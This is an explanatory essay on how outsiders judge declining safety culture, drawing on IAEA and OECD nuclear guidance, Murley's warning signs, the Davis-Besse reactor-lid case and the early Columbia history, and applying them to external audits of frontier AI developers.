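# Signs of declining safety culture at AI developers, and what disregard of outside reviews shows

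## What safety culture and outside review mean

Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how much attention safety gets when it competes with aims such as output, cost or speed. The phrase comes from nuclear power, where regulators and accident investigators have spent four decades learning to recognise organisations whose attention to safety is slipping. Researchers now apply it to companies building the most advanced AI. In both industries, outsiders who want to know whether an organisation is taking safety less seriously than it did cannot sit in on the meetings where managers weigh safety against a deadline. They have to judge from what the organisation publishes, what it shows visitors, and how it responds when a visitor reports a problem. People therefore give a lot of weight to the charge that a company "ignored" an outside review, but the charge can mean several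 different things.

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on that year's Chernobyl accident. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Role of the Nuclear Regulator in Promoting and Evaluating Safety Culture* (1999) explains that the accident called for a new idea because, where a whole organisation's safety values are weak, staff can ignore procedures, exceed operating limits and bypass even well-designed safety systems.

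The phrase had no settled meaning for five years, until INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which specialists usually call INSAG-4. It defined safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant, "as an overriding priority", get "the attention warranted by their significance". Because the definition covers individuals as well as organisations, good procedures are not enough if staff follow them mechanically. Attention must also be proportionate to significance, so an operator that spends heavily on small hazards and neglects a grave one does not meet the definition. Applying it therefore requires some idea of how grave each hazard is.

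In the IAEA's 1991 report, INSAG expected every organisation to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it filled the second half with evidence that someone could look for and an appendix of questions. These include whether the organisation acts on the results of safety reviews in good time, and whether its managers can name a change that followed from one. INSAG called reviews of safety performance, and management's responses to their findings, "important pointers" to the state of the culture. But it wrote the questions for organisations examining themselves, and an outsider who asks them may get no answer or a flattering one.

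### What an outsider can see of a culture

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided culture into three levels, and the IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002), a training guide, applied them to nuclear plants. The first level is visible practices, which Schein called artefacts, such as the written safety policy, award ceremonies and whether people wear their protective equipment. The second is the values the organisation professes, such as putting safety first or not blaming anyone for an honest error. The third and deepest is the assumptions that members take so much for granted that they rarely state them. The guide's examples are the beliefs that careless people cause accidents, that staff have to take risks to meet targets, and that a properly designed plant is inherently safe.

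The unstated assumptions explain the other two levels, but outsiders cannot observe them directly and insiders often cannot state them. Schein (2014), in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, thought little of using questionnaires to find them, because most questionnaires record how employees feel about their organisation and miss much of its culture. He recommended group interviews and described a colleague's method, which asks what the important rules of the work are, whether it is ever all right to break one, and, if so, why. In one New York case, operators working in manholes on a hot day had taken off their safety glasses because the lenses steamed up and they could not see. An auditor would have recorded a breach, and the company's rulebook would have shown a commitment to eye protection. Talking to the workers revealed that they thought they could break the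 rule when it got in the way of the job.

That kind of conversation needs access and some trust, and a newspaper reader or a member of parliament has neither. Even regulators with inspectors on site work mostly by inference. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concluded that nobody can really measure safety culture in numbers, and that a regulator should judge its outward effects and the quality of the plant's work processes. Britain's nuclear regulator takes a similar approach. Sugden (2024), in *Using Cultural “Warning Flags” within the Office for Nuclear Regulation*, compares culture to an iceberg and describes how inspectors infer what lies below the waterline from small visible signs. The theory behind this inference is thin, though. Packer (2002), in *A framework for the organizational assumptions underlying safety culture*, found that the nuclear literature had plenty on practices and stated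 values but showed a general lack of understanding of the underlying assumptions.

Schein doubted that an organisation has a single safety culture. Executives, engineers and operators each bring their own assumptions about risk. He quotes an executive who said, "I want the world's best and cost effective safety program", without noticing that his real concern was cost. An outsider who reads only the chief executive's statements learns at most what the executives assume.

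*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, argues that culture affects which safety actions people regard as legitimate, such as whether a junior pilot may overrule a senior one. It cites the scholar Silbey's warning against thinking of culture as something engineers can install, like an operating system. A company can set up a safety committee in a week, but the committee's existence is little evidence that anyone dares to use it. Likewise, under the IAEA's 2002 guide, a few symptoms of weakness do not establish a poor safety culture, though many together are a cause for concern.

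### Measures that move early and measures that move late

To say that safety culture has declined, an observer has to compare two points in time, and some measures change much later than others. A lagging indicator changes only after performance has fallen or harm has occurred. One nuclear example is the number of automatic trips, in which a reactor's protection system shuts it down without waiting for an operator. Most plants publish this number, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warned that by the time a bad trend appears, the plant is already well into its decline, and that the number gives few clues about the cause.

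A leading indicator is meant to change before harm occurs. A good candidate, suggested in the IAEA's 2002 guide, is the percentage of corrective actions that a plant has failed to finish on schedule. A missed deadline may not hurt anyone immediately, but a growing backlog suggests that managers are giving the time and money to something else. According to the guide, serious events often come some time after safety culture weakens. Leading indicators are useful only because of this delay.

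Plant-level evidence that leading indicators give early warning can be very limited. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) tested several candidate indicators in the nuclear industry, but only one plant had enough data for statistical analysis. Some indicators there differed significantly between the periods before two outages, which are shutdowns usually for refuelling and maintenance. One outage was rated successful and the other poor. This result is encouraging, but it compares only two outages, and a badly run outage is very different from an accident.

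Counts of overdue work can also mislead because managers attend to what their superiors measure. A manager who wants a better figure can finish the repairs, extend the deadlines, or mark unfinished items as finished, so the definition of "finished" matters.

### One finding, from report to checked repair

An outside review is an examination of an organisation's safety by people it does not employ. The organisation may have invited or paid the reviewers, or a regulator may have imposed them. A finding is one defect or recommendation stated in the review. A finding's disposition is how the organisation responds to it, whether by accepting it, rejecting it with reasons, or leaving it unanswered. Declared closure means the organisation says it has corrected an accepted finding. Verified closure means someone independent has checked that the correction works.

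In an invented example, a visiting team at a nuclear plant watches the monthly test of an emergency diesel generator, which has to start within ten seconds if the plant loses outside power. The team notices that the crew warms the engine before starting the clock, although the engine would be cold in a real blackout. The team's report therefore includes a finding that the test does not show that the generator can start cold in the required time.

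The plant's managers could reject the finding, perhaps by producing the results of cold starts that the team never saw. They could also file the report and do nothing. Or they could accept the finding in March and promise a correction by June. If an engineer rewrites the test procedure in May to forbid warming, and the plant then marks the item as complete, that is declared closure. The plant would not count the item as overdue, because it was marked complete before the deadline.

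Two weeks later, before the next monthly test, an inspector from outside the plant asks the crew to follow the new procedure. The engine takes fourteen seconds, which is still too slow, although the managers had told the truth about the paperwork. Mechanics find a sticking valve in the starting system and replace it. The inspector returns, times three cold starts at under ten seconds each, and signs the item off, so the plant now has verified closure. An outsider who read the plant's records in May would have found everything in place, even though the generator would have failed.

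### Five meanings of "ignoring a review"

The IAEA's 2002 guide lists failure to deal with the findings of independent external reviews among the symptoms of a weakening safety culture. According to the guide, ignoring these findings "could indicate" that safety is not a priority, or that the organisation is reluctant to accept proposals from outside. Anyone drawing either conclusion about a particular company needs to know what happened, because people say a company "ignored" a review when it never sought one, refused reviewers access, left a finding unanswered, rejected a finding with reasons, or claimed a correction that nobody has checked.

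The clearest case of disregard is when reviewers report a defect and the organisation has time to reply but does not. An assessor should still check that the finding reached someone with the authority to act on it, and that the organisation did not reply in private. Companies often do, so the absence of a press release proves very little. The IAEA's guide describes it as a healthy sign when an organisation tracks its progress and shares the information with those who carried out the review, so the reviewers are the people to ask about whether it replied.

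An organisation can reject a reviewer's finding without disregarding it, provided its reasons address the defect and a third person could test them. Reviewers may have seen an old version of a document or misunderstood a process, and an organisation that accepted every finding without argument would be showing deference more than care. A reply such as "We disagree with the report's tone" doesn't address the defect or give a third person anything to test. A habit of rejecting outside findings is more worrying than any single rejection, and it appears in the lists of warning signs that nuclear regulators drew up after Chernobyl.

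Refusing access is harder to judge, because AI companies, like nuclear sites, have some secrets that deserve protection. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. They also describe ways to give auditors access to such details, such as showing sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. A company that refuses one request but offers an arrangement of this kind may be acting reasonably. If it refuses every arrangement, confidentiality is a poor excuse, and the refusal starts to look like disregard of the review before it has begun.

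A company that never sought a review has no findings to disregard, and how much that omission means depends on industry custom. INSAG wanted every nuclear organisation to arrange regular reviews of its safety practices, and called it good practice to bring in outside experts. A nuclear operator that never does so departs from a norm more than thirty years old. A company in a young industry with few qualified reviewers might have a better explanation, at least for a while.

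A correction that nobody has checked may be sound. The diesel generator's managers believed in May that they had finished, so they were not disregarding anyone. But an outsider who has only their claim cannot tell whether the repair works or whether they only rewrote a procedure, so the fair description is "unverified". The organisation shows disregard if it obstructs a check, or if it knows the repair has failed and keeps the item closed.

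### How an AI developer differs from a nuclear plant

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Brundage and colleagues include companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, whether they train a model from scratch or substantially extend an existing one. These companies differ from nuclear plants in ways that affect almost every term defined above.

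The most obvious difference is legal. A nuclear plant runs under a licence, often with inspectors on site, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency says a regulator must have the authority to order a shutdown. In the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, a company needs no operating licence to train or release a model, so no official can threaten to suspend one. Reviewers of AI developers depend much more on the company's goodwill. When developers let assessors see non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues found that the developers can substantially influence a review's timing, scope and publication. When little is published about a review, the contract may therefore be as much the reason as the company's attitude to safety.

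AI models also change faster than reactors. A reactor that inspectors examined last year is the same today except for documented modifications. AI developers replace or alter their models within months, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. A company can therefore respond to a finding by saying that it concerned a model that no longer exists, which nuclear operators can seldom do. Sometimes that will be a complete answer. But if the new model has the same defect, the company could repeat this answer for years without correcting anything. Only a fresh check on the current model would show whether the defect remains.

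Nuclear engineers can estimate how much a defect matters using probabilistic safety assessment, a method of calculating how likely various chains of failures are to end in an accident. They still disagree, but about a shared calculation. AI has no equally accepted method. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of work that compares the two fields, lists possibly ambiguous safety goals among the special difficulties of regulating AI, along with opaque systems, control by technology companies and the sensitivity of the information involved. The survey still found researchers in this area fairly optimistic that national AI regulation can build on proven frameworks from older industries. INSAG's definition will be hard to adapt because it ties the attention a problem should get to the problem's significance. If experts cannot agree how significant a problem is, they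 will not agree how much attention it warrants, and a developer that rejects a finding may have a respectable argument that a reactor operator would lack.

Schein would have urged caution about applying signs from nuclear power to AI developers. He thought risks and working habits differ so much between industries that a safety programme from nuclear power might not work even for airlines. Some nuclear signs, such as leaking valves, have no direct counterpart at a software company, but unanswered findings and a growing backlog of overdue corrections do, provided that someone outside the company can see the list.

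## 1986 to 2000: nuclear regulators list the signs of decline

INSAG published 143 questions in 1991 but gave no direction on how to judge a culture from the answers, as Alexander (2004) noted in *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The IAEA's later guidelines for review teams expanded the questions but gave no such direction either. They advised teams to point out where a plant could do better and to avoid any grading or comparison. That is reasonable advice for an advisory visit, but a regulator with twenty plants and a limited number of inspectors has to compare plants.

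Regulators were also wary of addressing safety culture because it is largely a matter of management. As Alexander explains, their job is to make sure plants comply with safety requirements, and they are not supposed to interfere in management decisions unless a serious incident has happened or is about to. But after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had concluded that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were management problems, not hardware problems. Regulators needed something they could observe without taking over the manager's job, and in the late 1990s two international bodies, the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, drew up lists of outward signs of declining safety culture.

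The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 1999 report is the clearest of these. Thomas Murley, a former regulator, wrote it for a task group of senior regulators from seven countries. Its thirteen pages of practical advice contain no statistics and rely on what those regulators had seen at troubled plants.

### From weak culture to safety problems

In Murley's causal model, a weak safety culture that persists for some time leads to signs of declining performance, and actual safety problems follow if nobody finds and corrects the root causes. He presents this as an assumption and has regulators reason backwards, starting with performance, which they can observe, and then asking whether a weak culture explains what they see.

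For the first task, he gave inspectors a list of about fifty early signs of declining performance. Some are errors, such as leaving a valve in the wrong position. Others are habits, such as restarting the plant after an incident without a full analysis, or repeatedly putting off needed improvements. Another sign is a high number of "work-arounds", which operators improvise to cope with equipment that nobody has fixed.

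Inspectors had to collect such details because the published figures came too late. Murley's complaint about automatic trips also applied to the other standard indicators of the time (safety system failures, unplanned outages and the staff's total radiation exposure). He preferred to station experienced inspectors at the plant and occasionally send in specialist teams, who would see it with fresh eyes.

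INSAG trusted the figures somewhat more. In the IAEA's *Management of Operational Safety in Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-13, 1999), it listed ten headline indicators and treated a decline in a few of them as a useful early warning. But it warned that small numbers fluctuate enough to hide a trend. If a plant had one automatic trip last year and two this year, its rate has doubled, but the change may be due to chance. INSAG also warned that improvements take a long time to show up in a twelve-month rolling average. Deterioration is presumably slow to show up too.

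Murley warned that a high capacity factor, the share of a plant's maximum possible output that it actually produces, can hide deep-seated problems for years. Meanwhile, the backlog of corrective work grows until staff can only cope with each day's problems as they arise. Then some event that a healthy organisation might handle easily causes what he called "a virtual functional collapse of the organisation".

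This can happen with little outward sign. Suppose a hypothetical plant identifies fifty corrective jobs a month and completes forty-five. After five years it has a backlog of 300 jobs, which is more than six months' work, but its output may not have changed. Putting off repairs may even have increased output, since a reactor that is shut down for repairs generates no electricity.

The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) describes an overloaded plant as its workers see it. Managers respond to each problem ritually, by calling for a rewritten procedure or better training, or by telling employees to "take more care". Few of these responses fix anything. Employees begin to feel that their efforts are hopeless, and frustrated managers look for individuals to blame.

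The IAEA regarded a large accumulation of unfinished corrective actions as one of the most obvious signs of a weakening culture, and it offered a formula for tracking one. The formula compares the number of open actions, and the average time they have been open, with their values in a base month:

Corrective action index = 100 × √(quantity index × time index)

Both component indices equal 1 in the base month, so the overall index starts at 100. If an organisation has several divisions, the quantity index weights each division's count by how long its actions had been open in the base month. The time index weights each division's average age by how many actions it had open that month.

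In the IAEA's worked example, one division starts with ten actions open for an average of 30 days, and another with twenty open for an average of 45. A month later, each division has as many open actions as before, but the averages have risen to 45 and 60 days. This gives a time index of 1.375 and an overall index of 117. By the fifth month, the two divisions have forty open actions between them, ten more than at the start, but the averages have fallen to 20 and 25 days. The overall index is then 87.5, an apparent improvement.

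The improvement may be real, with staff reporting more problems and fixing them faster. But managers could get the same result by closing old items on paper and reopening them under new numbers.

### Thirty-nine signs of a weak culture

Murley's second list is for inspectors who have found declining performance and want to know whether culture is the cause. It has thirty-nine signs in seven groups, and he traced all of them to ineffective management.

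| Group | Signs |
|---|---|
| Management | No clear commitment to safety; top managers who lack nuclear experience, know little of plant activities or receive incomplete information; no anticipation of safety issues; isolation from outside views; too few talented managers; unwillingness to face difficult problems; poor teamwork between departments |
| Programmes | Poor work planning; cumbersome controls; problems that recur after correction; quality assurance and training kept apart from the running of the plant; no formal analysis of events |
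| Self-assessment | Outside organisations regularly find problems first; ineffective audits; superficial safety reviews; failure to learn from others; managers who do not want bad news; too little analysis of incidents |
| Accountability | No clear responsibility for fixing problems; missing or missed schedules; slow decisions; tolerance of poor work; ineffective internal inspection |
| Regulatory relations | A policy of disputing and defying the regulator; minimal compliance; a practice of delaying or deferring commitments |
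| Isolation | Little part in standards committees; no exchange of staff or information with other plants; absence from technical conferences; ignorance of safety research |
| Attitudes | Complacency; excessive self-confidence; resistance to outside suggestions; technical arrogance towards the regulator; no managers from outside; satisfaction with current performance |

Outsiders cannot see several of these signs without access to the plant. For example, they cannot easily tell whether top managers are receiving incomplete information. They can more easily observe the signs that concern relations with outsiders, because they are directly involved.

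Isolation has its own group in the list, and resistance to outsiders' views also appears under both management and attitudes. An assessor who only counted signs would therefore count much the same weakness three times. The IAEA argued in 1998 that managers who never see how others work come to believe that their own safety performance is satisfactory. The problem can also arise inside a single company, when staff at different plants stop talking to one another. Outsiders can easily check some of this by counting the committees and conferences an organisation attends, although attendance does not prove that anyone learned anything.

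One sign of decline is that outside organisations regularly find problems before the plant's own staff do. A plant can show this sign even if its managers accept every finding and make the repairs. INSAG similarly asked operators in 1999 whether they take corrective action before regulators or others make adverse comments. An assessor could often answer this from dated records. But comparing who found problems first can be unfair to a plant that invites many reviewers, because they have more chances to be first. The assessor should therefore ask how long the problem had existed and whether the plant's own checks ought to have caught it.

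In his signs about regulatory relations, Murley wrote of a "policy to dispute and defy" the regulator and a "practice" of delaying commitments, so one argument or one late reply is not enough. His earlier list, of signs of declining performance, also includes long delays in meeting commitments and inadequate replies to the regulator's letters. A missed deadline can be a performance problem with an ordinary explanation, but when managers miss deadlines habitually, and especially when they seem content to, the explanation is more likely to be cultural.

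Technical arrogance is harder to judge, and Murley did not define it. A plant's engineers often know their reactor better than the regulator does, and are sometimes right to say so. The best available test is probably whether they answer the regulator's argument or merely cite their own expertise. If they answer it, their confidence alone is weak evidence of arrogance.

The IAEA's 1998 list adds signs that arise when a regulator asks for something, including difficulty in obtaining information and a rise in requests to treat information as commercially confidential. The IAEA accepted that competition would create some pressure for secrecy, but thought an increase in these requests might be an early sign that barriers were going up. It also worried about plants that repeatedly ask to be excused from a requirement, particularly just before restarting after a planned outage. The underlying problem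 is the plant's poor planning, but a last-minute request leaves the regulator having to block production, which is costly.

By 2002 the IAEA had divided its list of symptoms into twelve that an organisation can readily detect in itself and nine that outsiders see more easily. The second group includes low status for quality assurance staff, whose findings other employees ignore, and a loss of "corporate memory", which shows when a company keeps rehiring former employees as consultants. It also includes deficiencies in the regulator, because inspectors who know nothing about safety culture will not notice it weakening.

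This second group includes failure to deal with the findings of independent external reviews, which the IAEA first listed as a separate symptom in 2002. The 1998 list had included the lack or failure of independent safety reviews, but "independent" there meant that the reviewer had not done the original work, so a colleague in the same organisation could qualify.

None of these lists can be used to score a plant by counting signs, and neither Murley nor INSAG gave an exact number of signs that would indicate decline. Murley conceded that even a good plant shows some of the signs from time to time, but said it is good because its staff soon find, analyse and correct the problems. He wanted careful evaluation where several signs had been present for some time and seemed to be correlated. INSAG-13 lists fourteen conditions that frequently occurred at plants with significant problems, and warns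 of a significant decline when a plant is weak in "more than a few" of them.

The IAEA's 1998 guide said that no composite measure of safety culture existed and that nobody was likely to find one. In 2002 the IAEA described a possible index of no more than about ten indicators. A poor rating would score −5, a satisfactory one 3, a good one 5 and a very good one 7. A plant with five very good ratings and five poor ones would score 10, while a plant rated satisfactory on all ten would score 30. Penalising serious weaknesses in this way is sensible, but someone still has to decide what counts as "poor", and the total does not show which indicator is failing. Murley thought that even employee surveys, which some operators found useful, were not yet a suitable tool for regulators.

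### Five stages, from over-confidence to collapse

Observers cannot tell from a list of signs how far a decline has gone, so writers on safety culture often use a five-stage model, which they commonly and correctly attribute to INSAG-13. The model is in paragraph 90 of that October 1999 report, and the IAEA's 2002 guide repeats it in a shorter form.

The first stage is over-confidence, which comes from good past performance and praise by independent evaluators. A favourable outside review can therefore contribute to a decline. The second stage is complacency. Minor events begin to occur, staff do too little to understand them, and managers delay or cancel some improvements.

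The third stage is denial. Minor events multiply and more significant ones begin, but people at the plant still believe the events are isolated. INSAG thought an organisation at this stage tends to reject negative findings from its internal auditors and self-assessments as invalid. It also carries out corrective actions unsystematically and ends improvement programmes early.

By the fourth stage, danger, a few potentially severe events have occurred. Managers and staff consistently reject criticism from regulators, other external organisations and internal auditors, and come to believe that the critics are biased. Those responsible for oversight often stay silent because they are afraid to bring bad news or confront the managers. In the fifth stage, collapse, everyone can see the problems, the regulator has to make special evaluations, and the company usually has to replace the management.

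The IAEA's shorter version blurs the distinction between the third and fourth stages. It says that in the third stage the organisation considers "findings from audits" invalid, but doesn't mention that INSAG meant internal audits. INSAG wanted people to recognise a decline after the first two stages, and at the latest early in the third. On its model, an observer who waits until the organisation dismisses outside reviewers, in the fourth stage, has waited too long. Only employees and internal auditors are likely to see the organisation dismiss internal findings before then.

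INSAG described the stages as a typical pattern and gave no figures for how often plants follow it. The IAEA added in 2002 that the model fits a long decline better than a sudden catastrophe that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. It also found that all the troubled organisations it had looked at in North America and Europe had been among the best performers in their early years. This fits the idea that decline begins with success, but the comparison leaves out early top performers that stayed good, so it cannot show whether success makes a plant more likely to decline. The model is best understood as a summary of how some bad cases unfolded. A company that rejects an outside review is not necessarily in the fourth stage, particularly if it has had no serious events and can give good reasons.

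INSAG mainly recommended self-examination. It wanted plants to run their own critical evaluations and have experienced people from elsewhere in the industry check them periodically, partly to stop managers from blaming bad results on "a run of bad luck". It warned that repairs are usually more extensive and expensive when plants leave outsiders to discover the weaknesses.

### From closer watching to an order to shut down

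Murley's task group was less hopeful that a plant already in decline would recover on its own. Its 1999 report describes such problems as "rarely self-correcting without sustained outside intervention". The claim appears in this report, though people sometimes attribute it to the sequel Murley wrote in 2000. He cited no study for it. Regulators also don't see plants that slip and recover before anyone notices, so self-correction looks rarer to them than it is. The claim is most believable for the cases he had in mind, in which special inspections kept finding signs of decline for months.

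The sequel, the second chapter of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Improving Nuclear Regulation* (2009), sets out what a regulator should do about such a plant. Murley called the method a graduated approach. It begins with enhanced attention, which is sometimes enough. At this point nobody knows whether the signs are everyday problems or something deeper, so inspectors study the plant's indicators more closely and run focused inspections, perhaps with a specialist in how organisations work. Murley expected many of these inspections to be inconclusive, but he wanted them documented anyway so that a trend would be visible later. The regulator also explains its concerns to the plant's managers, hears what they are already doing, and may suggest that they assess themselves.

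If the signs persist, the regulator moves to the follow-on response and takes the matter to the company's headquarters, where senior executives may not know the details of its concerns. Over several months of meetings, the two sides try to agree on what is wrong and what the company will do about it. The regulator may also suggest a review by industry peers or another third party, and a company that dismisses such a review at this stage is dismissing a fairly mild remedy. Murley advised against demanding a comprehensive improvement plan yet, because writing one could delay changes that the executives consider more fundamental, such as reorganising the site.

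While these talks go on, the regulator should be deciding when it would have to intervene. Murley gave it three questions:

1. Are operating events and problems becoming less frequent?
2. Are the operator's corrective actions producing real change?
3. Does the site's safety culture seem to be getting better?

If the answers are mostly positive, the regulator should let the operator continue, even if progress is slower than the regulator would like. If they are "objectively negative", the plant has probably crossed the threshold for further intervention. Murley also warned regulators not to let promises of improvement distract them from a continuing decline.

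Some of these questions are easier to answer than others. An outsider with a reliable record of events could attempt the first, although a plant that stopped reporting problems would seem to improve. Answering the second requires verified closure. The third raises the same difficulty that led regulators to look for outward signs, since Murley himself held that nobody can measure safety culture quantitatively. He also gave no rule for mixed answers, so although the questions help a regulator organise a judgement, two competent regulators could still disagree about the same plant.

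The last step is intervention, by which Murley meant requiring the operator to do things it probably would not do otherwise. He took the need for intervention as evidence that the operator was in some denial. The regulator now aims to get the company to accept that its problems are fundamental and to obtain a comprehensive plan for correcting them. The plan needs deadlines, adequate resources and a named person with the authority to carry it out. The regulator should also tell the public about the problem, if it has not already done so.

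The regulator then has to decide whether the plant can keep running. The plant may be unsafe to operate, or the changes it needs may be too distracting for staff to make while running a reactor safely. Murley thought it best for the operator to agree to a shutdown, but the regulator's judgement has to prevail. If the plant stays open, inspectors must also watch for mistakes by overworked staff, who have to carry out the improvement plan on top of their usual work.

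A plant that has shut down must meet certain criteria before it restarts. In one of Murley's examples, a plant has a large backlog of maintenance orders because its working practices are ineffective. It must change how it plans and schedules work as well as clear the backlog, and the regulator must agree that the changes address the root cause and appear to be effective. In another example, the plant retrains its workers in radiation protection, and the regulator waits for a period of better results before it considers the criterion met. After the restart, inspectors watch the plant more closely than usual for a while in case the problems return.

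Murley warned that regulators can intervene too early as well as too late. If a regulator steps in too early, the operator may dispute the nature and extent of the problem, or the regulator may disrupt improvements the operator was about to make. Early intervention could also weaken the principle that the operator is responsible for safety. If the regulator steps in too late, serious safety problems may appear before anyone has stopped the decline. He recommended that regulators afterwards review whether they could have detected the problems sooner, whether they had described them clearly to the operator, and whether their intervention was timely and proportionate.

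Waiting too long seems to have been the more common error. An IAEA working group that studied declining plants reported in 2002 that regulators had lacked criteria for when to act, and that some who noticed a gradual decline could not influence senior managers. The IAEA also found that neither the companies nor their regulators acted until problems were fairly serious. Murley's three questions were a start, but they left the threshold for acting to judgement, and the NRC did not write down more definite thresholds until some years later.

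## 1999 to 2005: warnings disregarded at Davis-Besse, NASA and BP Texas City

The NRC still had no definite threshold for acting on a weak safety culture in the autumn of 2001, when it had to decide whether to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Writers on safety culture often cite the case alongside NASA's loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. In all three cases, people had given relevant warnings, and inquiries later published accounts of how the organisation had responded. Those accounts are more mixed than the usual summary that the warnings were ignored.

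### Davis-Besse: acid on the reactor lid

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor. Water at about 2,150 pounds per square inch flows through its core, which sits inside a steel vessel with a domed lid. In reactors of this design, the control rods enter through about 69 nozzles in the lid. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If a nozzle cracks, a little water leaks out and boils away, leaving the acid on the lid. Dry boric acid crystals do little damage, but boric acid dissolved in water can corrode carbon steel quickly.

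This hazard was well known, and the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* of September 2002 traced its history. Operators had been reporting leaks from parts made of the same nickel alloy since 1986, and a cracked lid nozzle turned up at a French plant in 1991. In 1993, groups of American plant owners concluded that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid, but that staff would notice the acid during routine inspections well before the lid became dangerously thin. The NRC agreed and encouraged the industry to develop better ways of detecting small leaks, but no plant installed a system designed to find leaks from these nozzles.

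Staff would notice the damage in time only if the steel corroded slowly enough. In tests of nozzle leaks, boric acid solutions removed steel at up to about four inches a year. The lid at Davis-Besse was 6.63 inches thick, so at that rate a leak would corrode through it in about twenty months. The plant refuelled roughly every two years, and staff could examine the lid properly only during those shutdowns. The real corrosion may have been slower, but the test results cast doubt on the owners' assumption. Some people at the NRC knew about the results, but the task force found that most of their colleagues apparently did not.

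In the spring of 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles. These are more dangerous than cracks running along a nozzle, because the nozzle can break off and let the coolant escape. The NRC asked operators of the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. An industry programme led by EPRI put Davis-Besse in that group, along with every other reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox. By the end of November, operators had found cracked nozzles at all of those other reactors, and cracks running around nozzles at all but one.

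FirstEnergy, the company that ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown in spring 2002 to examine the nozzles. The NRC began preparing an order to close the plant on 31 December. After FirstEnergy supplied more information, the NRC let the plant run until 16 February, 47 days past the deadline, on condition that the company took precautions in the meantime and then examined every nozzle.

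Some of the reasons the company gave for rejecting the deadline were false, though the correspondence at the time would not have shown this. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted to federal prosecutors that its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing for the delay, and agreed to pay $28 million.

Workers discovered the damage on 5 March 2002, while repairing a cracked nozzle. The nozzle tipped sideways, which should have been impossible with more than six inches of steel around it. Next to it they found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches. The acid had eaten all the way through the carbon steel and exposed the stainless-steel lining, which was designed to resist corrosion, not to hold the pressure. According to Sugden, the remaining metal was three-eighths of an inch thick. The lining held, and nobody was hurt. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor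 Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary for the US Department of Energy, classes the discovery as a near miss and attributes it to chance.

The NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. FirstEnergy had let leaks recur for years, treated their symptoms in ways that limited the effect on production, and failed to learn from events at its own and other plants. At least twice before, staff at Davis-Besse had found a boric acid leak and put off dealing with it because they expected the corrosion to be trivial. The company's self-assessments were also ineffective. Several of these failings were on Murley's 1999 lists.

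The NRC did nearly as badly. Its inspectors had seen individual symptoms of a leak for years, but nobody put them together in the agency's assessments of the plant. In the spring of 2000, the senior resident inspector learned of boric acid on the lid but did not tell his supervisor or follow up. Managers at the regional office were busy with other plants that were already under closer supervision.

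Davis-Besse was not one of those plants, and the NRC generally considered it a good performer. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry runs to review its own plants, kept its ratings confidential, so the public could not use them. An outsider who knew only the plant's general reputation with the NRC would therefore have been reassured, even though the component that nearly failed had a poor rating.

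After the discovery, the NRC restated in a letter to the plant's management, NRC (2002), that Davis-Besse needed its approval to restart. Most outside reviewers lack this power. The plant stayed shut for about two years. The NRC also had to respond to criticism of itself. Its task force had made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* summary. The NRC's *Safety Culture Initiative Summary Results* (2005) describes staff plans to add safety culture to routine oversight.

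### Columbia: seventeen years of advice

No outside regulator could stop a shuttle launch. Congress had created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, but the panel could only advise NASA. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, a presidential commission under William Rogers recommended that NASA create a safety office with direct authority across the agency, independent of the programmes it checked.

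The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred*, the second part of its *Report Volume I* (2003), describes how NASA responded to this and later advice. NASA created the safety office but did not give it direct authority. Safety staff at the space centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, said that NASA should fund them centrally. NASA had still not done so when Columbia was lost.

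NASA carried out another of the Rogers reforms and later reversed it. It moved management of the shuttle from the Johnson Space Center in Texas to its headquarters in Washington, to prevent the communication failures that had contributed to the Challenger accident. An inspector could correctly have recorded this reform as complete in 1990, but in 1996 NASA moved management back to Johnson. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, objected that this restored the flawed structure of 1986, and he resigned when he lost the argument.

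NASA's leaders were under pressure to save money. The shuttle budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade, and the programme's workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. In March 1995 an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, told NASA that the shuttle was "a mature and reliable system". It recommended handing operations to a single contractor, reducing NASA's oversight, freezing the shuttle's design and trimming the safety organisation.

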